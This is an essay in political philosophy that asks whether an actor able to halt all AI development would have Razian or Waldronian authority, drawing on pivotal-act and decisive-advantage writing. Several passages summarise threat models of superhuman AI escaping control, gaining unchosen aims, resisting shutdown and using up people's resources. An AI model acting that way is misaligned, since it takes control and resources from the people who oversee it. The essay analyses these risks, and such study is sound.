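# Reasonable disagreement about AI risk as an objection to service-based authority

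## Authority as a service, and the case of one actor that halts AI

The service conception of authority is a theory of when one person or body can put others under a duty by giving them orders. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz set it out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On Raz's view, someone has authority over others if those others would act better on the reasons they already have by following that person's orders than by judging for themselves. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that people disagree in good faith about what their reasons require, so political authority must rest on a fair procedure and not on being right.

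Their dispute bears on a recurring case in writing about the dangers of AI, in which a company, state or coalition gains such a large lead in AI that no rival can resist it. This report calls it the halting actor. It stops every other project to build more powerful AI and tells developers and governments everywhere to comply. It believes that more powerful AI would probably end in catastrophe, so it thinks the halt serves everyone, including the people whose laboratories it closes. Do those people have a duty to obey? Raz did not write about this case, and the writers on AI strategy discussed below do not argue in his terms, so the argument from his theory to the halting actor is a reconstruction.

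The case comes from the idea of a "pivotal act", a term that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) defined. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the term spread when MIRI released a set of conversations in 2021. *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, limits the term to actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. One of its examples is a limited AI that prevents anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), preferably for a limited time and with acceptable collateral damage.

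*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes why some people expect one actor to get far enough ahead to halt all other AI programs. They argue that once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, human researchers no longer limit the pace of progress, and a small lead widens until nobody can close it. The leader then uses its systems to develop weapons, missile defence and cyberattacks that could disable a rival's ability to retaliate, which lets it stop all other AI programs by threat or attack. In a gentler version, a coalition of democracies wins the race and offers its rivals a share of the technology's benefits and a promise of non-interference if they give the technology up. Strategists call the winner's position a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines this as the ability to get one's way across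 all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely, and adds that it is "not at all clear" that anyone could have it, though the case considered here assumes that someone does.

Not everyone worried about AI endorses this plan. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues list a government-led project that seeks a global monopoly as one of three prominent proposals, alongside a voluntary moratorium and no restraint at all. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a version in which the United States races to "unilateral control over global AI development". Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, think that extinction is a likely result of the present course, yet they judge this project unacceptably dangerous. They rate its risks of war, loss of control of the AI and lasting bad government as high. They want an internationally agreed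 halt instead, and they count international legitimacy among its advantages.

### What Raz's theory requires

Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, explains the theory with a sick man called Andy, who knows nothing about medicine. Andy has a reason to take whatever drug will best help him recover, and he is more likely to take the right one if he does what Eboo, a doctor, tells him. So Eboo has authority over Andy about which medicine to take. Dave is also ill, but he is a doctor himself, and his mother, who likes to hand out folk remedies, has no such authority over him. Eboo might still have authority over Dave, because Dave may know slightly more than Eboo about the illness and yet choose worse when his feelings about being ill get in the way.

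Raz's *normal justification thesis*, or the service test for short, decides each of these cases. Under this test, the normal way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B will probably conform better to the reasons that already apply to B by accepting A's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly. For Raz, these reasons go beyond self-interest and include others, such as reasons to contribute a fair share to the common good. An actor that halts AI can therefore concede that a laboratory would lose money by stopping and still claim to serve the people who run it, since they have reason not to endanger everyone else.

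Raz grants this kind of authority only over people who would do better by obeying, and only for the directives that help them do better, so he doubts that any state has all the authority that states claim. The halting actor claims authority over a single technology, which is less than a state claims, but over the whole world, which is far more. It might have authority over a reckless laboratory but not over a careful one whose staff understand the danger better than it does. Similarly, it might have authority over the largest training runs (the computations that produce a new AI model) but not over modest medical software.

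Raz adds two further theses to the service test. Under the *dependence thesis*, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. The usual example is taxation. Citizens already have reason to pay their share, and the tax code gives them a fair and efficient way to do it. An actor that halts AI would violate this thesis if it closed rival laboratories to protect its market or its country's supremacy. It would then be acting on its own reasons rather than those of the people it directs, even if it claimed to act for humanity.

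According to the *preemption thesis*, a legitimate order replaces some of the reasons people had for and against doing something. They may still think about those reasons, but they should no longer act on them. Hershovitz illustrates this by comparing orders with requests. If I ask you to help carry my groceries, I expect you to weigh my request against whatever else you have to do. When Mary tells her son Patrick to wash the dishes, she does not mean for him to weigh her order against a game of tennis. Similarly, the director of a laboratory under a legitimate halt could still believe that her safety plan was good enough, and say so in public, but she could not start the training run for that reason.

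Critics of preemption reply that it cannot be rational to ignore the facts of a particular case because a rule or an order requires it. Raz answers that people should look out for clear mistakes and otherwise obey, since someone who reopens every decision loses the benefit of having an authority. This works well enough for a speed limit but less well for the halt, because people who think the danger is imaginary will regard the entire order as a clear mistake.

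Passing the service test is not enough. Raz adds an *independence condition*: on some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Authority* (2004, revised 2025) gives the example of government psychologists who could pick better friends for a man called Alf than he would. Alf should still choose his own friends. The same may be true of choosing a present for a parent, even if a friend has better taste.

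It is unclear whether AI development falls on Alf's side of the line. A laboratory that risks other people's lives seems very unlike a man choosing his friends, so the condition gives its owners little protection. Nations have a better case. The philosopher Anna Stilz, whose view the encyclopedia discusses, holds that people have an interest in living under institutions that in some way reflect their own judgements and priorities, and that without such institutions large parts of their lives can come to seem hostile and beyond their grasp. An outsider's permanent ban on a general-purpose technology could have that effect, but a six-month halt to a few dangerous experiments probably would not. Stilz also allows others to override people who refuse to recognise the basic requirements of justice, so even on her view a nation could not use its independence to justify putting its neighbours at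 risk.

In *The Problem of Authority*, which revisits the theory twenty years later, Raz grants that the account is thin and may appear too thin. He defends it with modifications, and his later version also requires that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate.

### Force, duty and the right to rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three senses in which the halting actor could "have authority", and an argument for one may not support the others. The weakest is a liberty to rule, which means that someone does no wrong in issuing and enforcing directives, whether or not anybody has a duty to comply. The next is a power to impose duties. When a legislature sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, for example, it gives drivers a duty to keep to 55 that they did not have before. The strongest is a right to rule, which adds that people owe their obedience to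 the ruler, who has standing to demand it.

A halting actor could have the liberty to use force without the power to give binding orders. Suppose a laboratory is about to start a training run that really would kill millions of people, and only disabling its computers will prevent this. Many people would say that whoever can disable them may do so, much as a bystander may knock a gun from a killer's hand. This does not give the bystander the power to tell the killer, or anybody else, what to do next week. Likewise, a laboratory that hid its chips from the halting actor would not breach a duty to obey, although it might do wrong by endangering everyone. Some philosophers also recognise a duty not to interfere that does not include a duty to obey. Governments could have a duty not to interfere with the enforcement without having to close their own programs on command.

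Raz's theory is about the power to impose duties, whereas expertise gives people a reason to believe something. A meteorologist has expertise about the weather, while a police officer directing traffic has authority over where people drive. If the halting actor is right about AI risk, others have reason to believe what it says, but it takes a further argument to show that they must also obey. The power to impose duties also differs from mere coercion. In an example from the philosopher David Estlund, cited in the encyclopedia, a dictator's child gives an order, and the father's government will answer disobedience with violence. People have an excellent reason to do what the child says, but the child has no authority over them. The threat of a strike on their data centers would give developers the same kind of reason.

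Stephen Darwall thinks that the service test cannot establish even the power. His example is a financial adviser whose client would make more money by following every instruction. Darwall argues that this case passes Raz's test, yet the adviser has no standing to demand obedience, and the client is not accountable to the adviser for ignoring the advice. Raz replies that a duty need not be owed to the person who imposes it, so the adviser's lack of a right to rule is irrelevant. He can also say that people may choose not to pursue wealth, which makes the adviser's instructions only conditional recommendations. The second reply is more useful for the halting actor, because nobody may opt out of the reasons against killing everyone. The first reply implies that even a successful service argument shows only that developers have a duty to stop, not that they owe this duty to the halting actor.

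Thomas Christiano gives a harder example, adapted from a story by Bernard Williams. The Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. George is bad at this kind of work, and he sees that he can slow the production of weapons by taking the job and doing it as they direct. He therefore conforms better to his own reasons by following Nazi orders, so under the service test the Nazis seem to have authority over him. Nathan Adams proposes that an authority must also be trustworthy and must recognise the responsibility that comes with changing what other people have reason to do. A similar condition is needed for an actor that halts AI, because otherwise a regime that stopped its rivals purely to dominate them would acquire authority over them if the halt happened to save their lives.

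### The argument for the halting actor

With these pieces in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Developers and governments already have reasons that bear on whether to build more powerful AI. The danger to human life weighs against it, and the cures and wealth it might bring weigh in favour.
2. If each acts on its own judgement, all of them will go on building, because none can afford to stop alone.
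3. The halting actor can make all of them stop, and it bases its order on their reasons and not on its own gain.
4. The halting actor tracks what those reasons require better than the developers and governments do. *This is the premise that disagreement attacks.*
5. Whether to build more powerful AI is not a matter on which deciding for oneself counts for more than deciding well.
6. An actor of which all this is true has the power to impose duties by its directives.
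7. So developers and governments have a duty to stop when the halting actor tells them to, and may not act on their own contrary view of the risk.

Some evidence supports the second premise. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a race between developers who "wish, or claim to wish," to slow down but cannot, because the others would overtake them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear losing the frontier to China if they slow down alone, and that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to hopes for AI. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all would do better if all stopped. Some developers may only claim to want to slow down, since a company that would race anyway has good reason to blame its competitors.

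Raz also calls coordination a major factor, perhaps the main one, in the legitimacy of political authorities. Which side of the road people drive on hardly matters so long as they all pick the same one, and a government that can enforce a choice has authority over it even if it knows no better than anyone else which side to pick. If the halt were like this, the halting actor's power to stop everyone would be enough to give it authority, and the argument would not need the fourth premise.

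Raz counts something as a coordination problem only if the great majority have sufficient reason to prefer doing what the great majority does. This is plainly true of roads, but it is true of AI only if a world in which everyone stops is better than one in which everyone carries on. A person who thinks delay would lead to more deaths than speed denies that. Someone has to judge which world is better before there is anything to coordinate on, and under this argument the halting actor makes that judgement.

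A government could also agree that everyone should stop and still not need a halting actor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) holds that a halt works only if it extends to all countries, and proposes achieving this through a treaty led by the United States and China. The service test compares obeying the halting actor with acting on one's own judgement, and a government may well judge that it should negotiate. The second premise is therefore strongest when a treaty is out of reach or would come too late.

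That leaves the fourth premise, which contains two claims. The halting actor has to be better than its subjects at estimating how dangerous more powerful AI would be and what would be lost by halting it. It also has to be better at deciding how much risk is worth taking for how much benefit, and for whom, which is a question of value that engineering knowledge can't settle. Andy's case is easier because he wants to get well, nobody disputes that he should, and Eboo has medical training that he lacks. Hershovitz says that medical experts are easier to identify than moral and political experts, and that some people deny the latter exist.

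The halting actor's lead in AI does not help it here either. A lead is good evidence of skill at building AI, weaker evidence of skill at forecasting what AI will do to the world, and hardly any evidence of good judgement about what other people should give up. A doctor can point to patients who recovered, but if the halt works, no one will see the catastrophe it prevented, and people who never believed in the danger will take the uneventful years as a sign that there was none. When the halting actor gives the order, its main support for the fourth premise is its own assessment of AI risk, which the people it commands dispute.

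## Waldron's argument from disagreement to fair procedure

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron argues that elected legislatures, rather than courts, should have the last word on people's rights, and he opposes bills of rights that let judges strike down statutes. To make this case, he has to explain why people should obey a statute they think is unjust. His explanation, most of it in chapter 5, counts against anyone who claims a right to rule because they judge better than others, and the halting actor makes a claim of that kind.

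Waldron does not number his steps, but they go roughly like this:

1. A group needs one common decision on some matter.
2. Its members disagree in good faith about what the decision should be.
3. They also disagree in good faith about who is best placed to judge.
4. So an instruction to do what is right, or to obey whoever judges best, returns the group to the dispute it was trying to settle.
5. The group therefore needs a procedure that its members can use without first agreeing on the answer.
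6. A procedure that gives each member's view equal weight settles the matter and respects every member, including those who lose.
7. The result therefore binds everyone until the same procedure changes it, whatever its merits.

Suppose a town has a single water supply. Some residents want the council to add fluoride to protect children's teeth, and others want it to leave the water alone.

### A common decision amid disagreement

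Waldron calls the situation in the first two steps the circumstances of politics. According to Latham-Gambi (2020), in *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics*, he defines this as a situation where people feel the need for a common framework, decision or course of action, even though they disagree about what it should be. The name copies the "circumstances of justice", an idea used by David Hume and John Rawls. People need rules for sharing only because goods are scarce and generosity is limited. Similarly, they need politics only because they have to act together and disagree.

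The town is in this position because its residents share one water supply. They can leave a disagreement about the nature of justice unresolved, but the town has to either fluoridate the water or not. Latham-Gambi also distinguishes disagreement from a clash of interests. Two people who both intend to take the last biscuit are in conflict, but they disagree only if each thinks he ought to have it.

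If the pessimists, who expect advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, are right, AI development resembles the water supply. One laboratory's system could kill people everywhere, and no country could opt out. Skeptics, who doubt that the danger is nearly that large, think each country can regulate the industry for itself, so they don't feel the need for a common decision that Waldron's definition requires. Pessimists can answer that leaving everyone free to build also forces one outcome on everybody, since people who would refuse the risk have to bear it anyway. This is a good answer if the risk is serious, but skeptics deny that it is, so the two sides already disagree about the first step, whether a common decision is needed. And if the rivals only want supremacy over each other, they are like the two people with the biscuit, and they need a bargain more than a theory of authority.

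Latham-Gambi adds a condition that would be harder to meet for a worldwide halt. People can have political disagreements only if they see themselves as a public with affairs in common, and they need institutions to sustain that sense. The town has a council and elections. Humanity has treaties and international bodies, but a developer in Shenzhen and a voter in Ohio probably don't think of themselves as members of one public that has to decide about AI.

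Waldron does not give weight to every objection. Estlund (2000) points out in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement* that a citizen might reject a proposal because it gives too much power to the fairies or fails to make him king, and neither objection could reasonably stop anyone. Waldron has in mind people who have thought about the matter and want a just answer. He denies that when two such people disagree about rights, one of them must be corrupt or morally blind. In the town, both camps have read the studies and want healthy children.

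### Why being right does not settle the matter

Suppose the town decides to leave the question to whoever understands it best. Dentists know most about tooth decay and toxicologists know most about safe doses, but neither profession is trained to judge whether a council may medicate people without their consent. Some parents will say the decision belongs to the people whose children drink the water.

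Waldron finds the same pattern in disputes about rights. According to *Disagreement and an Australian Bill of Rights* (2002), a review essay on his book, he lists several rival views about who decides such questions best. Some people favour those with enough at stake to decide responsibly, and others trust ordinary people to weigh their own interests against other people's. Some think finding the truth about rights takes a scholar's wisdom, while others think academic hair-splitting gets in the way of clear thought.

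A person's role can matter as much as their ability. In *Judges as moral reasoners*, Waldron considers the possibility that judges are worse than legislators at reasoning about rights because their position makes them approach moral questions legalistically, and not because they are morally inept. A similar doubt applies to judgments about AI risk. The engineers who build the most capable systems know them best, but many have a financial or career interest in how the risk is judged. Outside academics are more independent but have less access to the systems. Members of the public usually have neither access nor training, yet they would bear most of the consequences.

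Waldron concludes that people who disagree about rights, and about how to reason about them, cannot as a group follow an instruction to give authority to whoever is most likely to be right. Each side would follow it sincerely and appoint someone different. The same would happen if the world agreed to let whoever best serves humanity decide about AI. Pessimists would choose the actor that would halt AI development. Accelerationists, who think delay does more harm than speed, would choose the builders. Skeptics would see no reason to give anyone such power.

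*Democracy and Disagreement* (Eisgruber 2002) describes an exchange between Waldron and the political theorist Charles Beitz about equal respect. Beitz thinks that equal respect depends on how decisions treat people as well as on whether they had a vote. Waldron accepts this broader sense of respect but says that a society cannot use it to choose a procedure. People need the procedure because they disagree about which outcomes are respectful, so an appeal to outcomes would, in a phrase Latham-Gambi quotes, "reproduce not resolve" the problem.

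A halting actor that claims to respect everyone by keeping them alive is making Beitz's point, which is a sensible one about respect. But an accelerationist can answer that the halt also fails to respect people, because it leaves them to die of diseases that AI might have cured. If the halting actor then designs the decision process so that its own answer wins, it has assumed what it needed to show.

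### Equal weight and majority decision

Up to the fifth step, Waldron's reasoning is close to that of Thomas Hobbes, whom he quotes in the epigraph of his book. In Eisgruber's summary, Hobbes argues that people fight because they disagree about justice, and that the fighting is so destructive that they do better to accept some decision-maker than to insist on the right answer. This argument suits the halting actor very well because any decision-maker will do. The actor only has to be irresistible to end the dispute over AI, and it doesn't have to be wiser than anybody else.

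Waldron departs from Hobbes at the sixth step by requiring the procedure to respect people as equals. He thinks majority voting does this by giving each person's view equal weight when the group selects one view as its own. Waldron supports this with an account of rights in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, where he argues that to call someone a right-bearer is to express confidence in that person's ability to think responsibly about how their interests relate to other people's. Someone with that ability is also competent to help decide what rights people have, so Waldron calls participation in lawmaking "the right of rights".

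If a town votes to add fluoride to its water, the residents who lose have still had their judgement counted, as they would not have if a panel of dentists had decreed it. They also do not have to pretend that the vote persuaded them. On Waldron's account, legislation records who won, and the winners need not claim that they were right.

Other procedures are equal too. A town could put every resident's opinion into a hat and adopt whichever one it drew. Waldron replies that majority voting gives each person a greater chance of determining the outcome, and that equality is better served at a higher level than at a lower one. Estlund checks the mathematics. With an odd number *n* of voters, one person's vote decides the outcome when all the others tie. If each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, the probability of a tie is

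$$\frac{\binom{n-1}{(n-1)/2}}{2^{\,n-1}}$$

whereas in the lottery each person's chance is 1/*n*. With 101 voters, this gives each of them about an 8% chance of being decisive under majority rule and about a 1% chance in the lottery. Estlund agrees with the calculation but doubts that fairness alone explains why anyone should care about decisiveness, since a coin toss is fair as well.

Voting might also have authority because it tends to produce good decisions. Waldron raises this possibility in a later essay on majority decision, alongside the view that voting is simply a fair way to treat people as political equals. According to a review in the London Review of Books, his companion volume, *The Dignity of Legislation*, contains both ideas. The first appears there as a theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, which says that if each voter is more likely than not to be right,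 a majority is more likely to be right than the average voter. For example, if three people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority will be right 64.8% of the time. The theorem gives little reason to trust a majority on a question where most voters might do worse than chance, and people disagree about whether AI risk is such a question. Waldron does not rely on the theorem for his account of authority, and Estlund notes that his remarks about the wisdom of large groups play no part in that account.

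Waldron also denies that superior numbers alone ever give one group of people the right to decide for another. He thinks a majority decision is legitimate only if the people who must obey it have free speech, freedom of association, an equal part in the process and surely other rights as well. For instance, he takes seriously Ronald Dworkin's claim that a majority cannot bind someone whose interests the community treats with contempt. *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (Waldron 2006) likewise starts from four assumptions about a society, the first of which concerns its democratic institutions.

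These conditions rule out some easy fixes for the halting actor. Suppose the actor is a coalition of democracies, and each member's parliament votes for the halt. The citizens of those countries have had a say, so the coalition has a good claim to obedience from laboratories in those countries. It has no such claim on laboratories in China, whose people are not represented in any of those parliaments. A worldwide poll would come closer to meeting the conditions, but a majority that gave no thought to the poor countries with most to gain from AI would fail the test of concern for everyone's interests.

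### Respect for law and the duty to obey

Waldron writes about respect in two senses. A fair procedure shows respect to the people whose views it counts, and those people owe respect to the law that results. Neither sense amounts to a duty to obey. *Law and Disagreement* holds that a law deserves respect as the community's own decision once the legislature has voted on it, whatever the merits of its content. *The Authority of Law in the Circumstances of Politics* (2007) quotes this passage and connects it to Waldron's account of authority.

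Someone can respect a law without having a duty to obey it. A French citizen may respect an act of the Canadian parliament as the Canadians' own decision, and would be arrogant to treat it as a mere mistake, but she has no duty to do what it requires. In the town, an opponent of fluoride who respects the vote will not call it void, though she may campaign to reverse it. A duty to obey would also require her to pay her water bill and leave the dosing equipment alone.

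Waldron reaches the duty only near the end of chapter 5, where he says majority decisions have "constraining authority". Estlund reads this as an obligation to obey. Weck (2011), in *Two Moral Task Accounts of Democratic Authority*, quotes the central passage, where Waldron argues that because the problem is important and compelling, and the procedure deals with it respectfully, each citizen should not insist unreasonably on his own solution if this is likely to leave the problem unsolved.

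Weck objects that one citizen's insistence almost never has that result. He calls the assumption that it does Hume's mistake, because Hume argued that people must obey government since society could not otherwise survive. Society survives much disobedience, and the town's fluoride programme will survive one resident who refuses to pay. So even if wrecking a collective solution would be wrong, it does not follow that each person has a duty to obey each law.

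AI may be an exception to Weck's objection. If pessimists are right that a single uncontrolled system could be catastrophic, then one laboratory's defiance could defeat the halt, and Waldron's reasoning would place a stricter duty on developers than it places on most citizens under most laws. But that duty would arise only if the halt came from a respectful procedure. The actor imposing the halt meets at most the first of Waldron's two conditions, an urgent problem, and skeptics dispute that there is one.

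Latham-Gambi would instead ground the duty in people's commitment to a political community. He points out that law keeps its authority even when it fails to settle a disagreement. In *Riggs v Palmer* (1889), a New York court had to decide whether a man who had murdered his grandfather could inherit under the grandfather's will. The judges agreed that letting him inherit would be unjust but disagreed about what the law required, and all of them still had to follow the law as best they could determine it. Latham-Gambi infers that people obey the law to affirm their commitment to the community, whether or not the law settles their disagreement. This is a reasonable account of why citizens obey their own parliament, but it gives a foreign laboratory no reason to obey the halting actor, because the two don't share a political community.

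Perhaps an actor that halts AI does not need anyone to have a duty to obey it. When Estlund presented his criticisms at a conference in 1999, Waldron proposed that the duty to obey depends on a justification that the person bound could accept, but that the state may coerce reasonable objectors without one. Under this proposal, the actor could close laboratories by force without claiming that their owners had wronged anyone by staying open.

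Estlund replies that the proposal undermines Waldron's own case for voting. If a state may coerce people on grounds they reasonably reject, it could have enforced the best laws, whatever they were, without a majority. This reply seems right. Waldron's argument would defeat its own purpose if it forbade judges to impose their view of justice but let a company with overwhelming power impose its view of AI risk.

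### Two readings of the argument

Suppose the pessimists are correct and the halt saves everyone. Waldron's text still supports two complaints by the accelerationists and skeptics, which rest on different premises.

On one reading, the problem is that nobody can identify the better judge in a way that others can accept. This reading depends on the third step, disagreement about expertise, and on that disagreement persisting. Some judges may still be better than others. The town's dentists may well be right about fluoride, and may even know it, but an opponent who trusts the toxicologists has been given no reason she can recognise to defer to the dentists.

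The complaint no longer holds if the parties find a test they all accept. Both camps in the town might agree in advance to compare children's teeth with those in a neighbouring town after ten years, and to abide by the result. AI developers and their critics could in principle agree on an experiment that would show whether a system was escaping human control. If they did and the pessimists' prediction came true, the skeptics could no longer say that nobody had shown them who judged the danger better, though they could still disagree about how much risk was worth taking.

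Another weakness of this reading is that it supports only the first five steps. If nobody can identify the better judge, the group needs a way to decide without finding one, and Hobbes's sovereign provides that. The halting actor could accept everything Waldron says about expertise and reply that somebody has to decide and that it happens to be able to do so. To reach equal votes, Waldron has to add that people are entitled to a say.

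The other reading rests on that entitlement, and holds that imposing a correct view still wrongs the people who reasonably reject it. This reading needs the moral premise that people have a right to share in decisions that bind them, and do not lose it by being mistaken. Waldron supports something close to this premise by quoting Dworkin, his opponent on judicial review. Dworkin imagines a group of experts who can overrule legislation and always improve it, for instance by setting fairer income taxes. He says there would still be "a loss in self-government which the merits of their decision could not extinguish".

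Both readings appear in Waldron's reply to Dworkin's claim that the United States is a more just society because its courts can strike down laws. Waldron's first complaint is that he doubts anyone can verify this. It would mean comparing the actual country with one that never had judicial review, and weighing *Brown v. Board of Education*, which ruled against racial segregation in schools, against about 150 labour laws that courts struck down between 1885 and 1930. His second complaint is that even if the claim were true, it would involve a troubling trade-off between justice and democracy. Both complaints would also apply to a halting actor's claim to have prevented a catastrophe.

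Eisgruber points out that Waldron must hold either that no undemocratic institution is better at identifying what justice requires, or that such institutions exist but the commitment to democracy outweighs whatever they would add. Eisgruber finds Waldron's case strongest when it rests on the idea that people are entitled to govern themselves by their own judgements, especially on the most important questions. Hershovitz argues that Raz's service test cannot explain when a democracy is legitimate.

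If the pessimists are right, only the second complaint is secure, because it would hold even if they proved their case in terms that the others accept. But it may not always be decisive, since Dworkin describes a loss and Waldron describes a trade-off, and people sometimes accept losses for something more important. Losing a say over tax rates in exchange for somewhat fairer taxes looks like a bad trade. Losing a say over AI in order to survive would also be a real loss, but it is much less obviously a bad trade.

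### Why the argument does not depend on denying moral truth

In *The Irrelevance of Moral Objectivity* (1992), Waldron argues that whether moral truths exist makes no difference to whether judges should have the last word. He used the same title for chapter 8 of the book. Some other opponents of judicial review think that moral questions have no right answers, so judges cannot be better than anyone else at finding them. Waldron does not rest his case on this claim, even though he is an emotivist, which means he thinks that moral words mainly express and evoke feelings and do not report facts.

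Waldron argues that even if moral facts make some judgements true and others false, a judge who strikes down a law can consult those facts only by forming an opinion about them, as the legislators who passed it did. He concludes that the judge imposes an opinion on the people in the case, whether or not it is true. To do better, he argues, judges would need a method of settling moral questions that the other side also accepted.

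*Disagreement and an Australian Bill of Rights* reports that Waldron thinks most working scientists accept a broad conception of method that is independent of their particular disputes. Moral theories have no comparable shared method, since each has its own account of what counts as a justification. For example, a utilitarian and a believer in natural rights disagree about euthanasia and about what would count as evidence.

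The dispute about AI is only partly moral. Researchers on both sides can run the same experiment to see whether a given system resists shutdown, but no experiment will show whether a 5% chance of catastrophe is worth a good chance of curing most cancers. Waldron's contrast with science therefore makes his argument stronger against the halting actor's view of acceptable risk than against its view of the danger. Even on the danger, though, the present evidence concerns existing systems, while the halting actor's case depends on systems nobody has built.

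Waldron may overstate how little moral truth matters. If there are moral facts, some people could be reliably better than others at discovering them, and his third step would then describe a practical difficulty that might one day go away. Such expertise is impossible without moral facts, so their existence makes some difference to the first reading of his argument. It doesn't affect the second reading, because people can have a right to share in a decision even when someone else knows the correct answer.

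### Authority between institutions

The examples so far concern a public body and the people it governs, but the halting actor would mostly give orders to governments and companies. In *Authority for Officials*, Waldron (2003) asks when one official or institution has authority over another. Raz usually discusses a citizen who faces an official's directive. Waldron thinks this leaves out much of what authority does, since courts, ministries and legislatures also have to decide when to defer to one another.

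His best-known example concerns the United States Congress and the Conference of Catholic Bishops. Suppose the bishops' proposals for welfare reform are regularly better and fairer than what Congress enacts. The bishops would then pass the service test, because Congress would act better on its own reasons by following them. Yet nobody thinks the bishops have authority over Congress.

Raz answers that the American constitution prevents Congress from accepting such an authority. He says that what an institution can do depends largely on its constitution, formal or informal. He also cites subsidiarity, the principle that governs how powers are divided between the European Community and its member states, and argues that the service test explains well enough why lower authorities defer to higher ones. *The Authority of Law in the Circumstances of Politics* sides with Raz and adds that institutions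 can divide work without one ranking above the other, as when a parliament and a court each respond to the other's decisions.

Raz's answer defends his theory against the case of the bishops, but it also makes the halting actor's authority harder to justify. Most governments have no power under their own constitutions to take binding orders from a foreign company. An elected government that did so would be handing over decisions that its voters had entrusted to it. The halting actor could invoke subsidiarity to argue that states should defer to a higher body on dangers that cross borders. But the European states set up their higher body by treaty and kept a part in running it, whereas the halting actor would have appointed itself.

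The same article argues that fair procedures should choose only among morally acceptable options, which would limit Waldron's claim that the result of a fair procedure binds whatever its merits. A libertarian who thinks redistribution is unjust may still tolerate a tax that pays for universal health care, but most citizens would not tolerate open racial discrimination, however many people had voted for it. Pessimists will say that a race to build superintelligence is also outside the acceptable range, so no legislature could bind anyone to tolerate it. They may be right, and a government that agreed would then have good reason to close its own laboratories. But that would not give a rival company the authority to order the closure, just as a bad welfare law passed by Congress would not give the bishops the authority to enact another.

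## How pessimists, accelerationists and skeptics each answer the service test

Pessimists, accelerationists and skeptics disagree about whether a halt would serve the people who have to obey it. Pessimists think it would save those people's lives. Accelerationists think it would leave many of them to die of diseases that AI could cure. Skeptics think it would give one actor enormous power in order to prevent something that probably won't happen.

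### The pessimists

The best-known statement of the pessimists' case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default. Developers make a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it does well at its training tasks, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read those numbers well enough to tell what the system would do if it were much more powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a system to end up with aims that its makers never chose. If it were also far more capable than people, it could use up the land and energy they need to live, even if it had no hostility towards them. Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from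 accidents, but they could not learn from an accident that killed everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a worldwide ban. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes their proposal as a treaty of unlimited duration covering advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. He adds that they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* quotes Yudkowsky as saying he will call the book a success if it helps bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down, and that anything else would be a "sad little consolation prize". MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty says the ban has to reach everybody because catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone, anywhere, builds superhuman AI with present methods.

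If this is right, a halt easily passes the service test. A developer who continues because she trusts her own safety plan is acting against her strongest reasons, including her reason to stay alive. But the argument also applies to the halting actor, because "anyone" includes that actor. If it gained its lead by building superhuman AI, it has already done what the halt is supposed to prevent. The pessimists' case therefore supports a halting actor only if it can stop everyone else with AI that is less than superhuman. Yudkowsky and Soares, like Barnett and Scher, want a treaty rather than a single enforcer.

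Many worried researchers are less certain of disaster. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gives extinction at least a 10% chance and calls that "ridiculously high", according to the Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

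### The accelerationists

Bostrom became known for warning about superintelligence, but his 2026 paper is the most careful recent argument for building it fairly soon. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. The patient may die during the operation but will certainly die without it. He thinks this comparison fits better than the common one with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths.

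His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that the average person alive today has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old, whose yearly risk of death is so low that someone who faced it for ever would live about 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With *x* as the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

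$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on how good the medicine is. If success gave people 60 years instead of 40, launching would raise life expectancy only if the risk was below 33%.

Bostrom then allows for researchers making AI safer during a delay. The best delay is then usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. He also expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system and can test it. So for many of the settings he tries, the best plan is to move quickly until artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do roughly whatever people can) is possible, and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. An actor that stopped everyone for a year at that point might be doing what Bostrom recommends, but one that enforced a permanent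 ban would not. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

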